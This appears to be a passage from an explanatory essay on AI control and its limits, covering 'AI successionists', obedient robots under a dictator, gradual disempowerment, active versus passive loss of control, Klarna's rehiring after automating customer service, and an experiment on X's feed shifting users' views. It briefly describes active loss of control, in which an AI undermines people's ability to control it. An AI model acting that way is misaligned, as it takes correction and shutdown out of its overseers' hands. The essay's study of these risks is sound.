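People may also care about being in charge for its own sake. Imagine an adult whose parents secretly arrange a good job, a pleasant house and a happy marriage for him. He might be angry when he found out, even though he liked everything they chose. A kind AI that nobody can overrule would still disappoint people who feel this way, as Gomez's view implies. Others would welcome it. Chin and colleagues describe a growing group of "AI successionists" who are open to digital minds replacing humanity.

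### Bad outcomes under full control

People can also keep control over every AI and still get outcomes they dislike. The simplest case is when the wrong people have control. A dictator with an army of perfectly obedient robots can stop or correct any of them at any time, but that doesn't help the people the robots police. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas these robots would always follow the order, so better control over the agents could make the outcome worse for nearly everyone.

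Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a less dramatic way that losing control could lead to outcomes people dislike in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that the economy, culture and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less incentive to look after people. No AI has to disobey anyone for this to happen. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have done so, and a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to worry about voters.

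Barrett and colleagues make a similar distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's ability to control it, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. In the passive case, the off switch may still work, but if hospitals, banks and power stations all depend on the system, shutting it down could do more harm than people are willing to accept.

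Existing examples are much milder. Chin and colleagues discuss the payments company Klarna, which sharply reduced its hiring and reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The assistant handled routine questions quickly, but service got worse, especially on unusual cases. The chief executive admitted that the company had cut costs too far, and Klarna began hiring people again.

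Klarna's reversal shows that a company can undo a bad decision about AI. It is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment, though, because Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about AI that works well, and Klarna changed course when its AI did the job badly. If the AI had done the job better than people, Klarna would have had no commercial reason to rehire anyone.

AI may also change what people want. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative. The shift remained after they went back to a chronological feed. X's owners could have changed or switched off the algorithm at any time, so nobody had lost control of it. We can't tell from one experiment on one platform how large such effects are in general, and some users may have been pleased with their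 new opinions. But if AI influences people's goals, their satisfaction with the outcome is no longer good evidence that they chose it.

People do sometimes correct a problem collectively. When scientists found that industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer has begun to recover. Chin and colleagues give this as an example of humanity noticing a problem, deciding what to do and acting. It was an easier case than gradual disempowerment in some ways, because scientists could measure the damage and companies could use other chemicals. The loss of human influence is harder to measure, and every step towards it may benefit whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues propose finding ways to estimate how much influence people are losing, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening that of people, none of which an off switch on each AI would achieve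 by itself.
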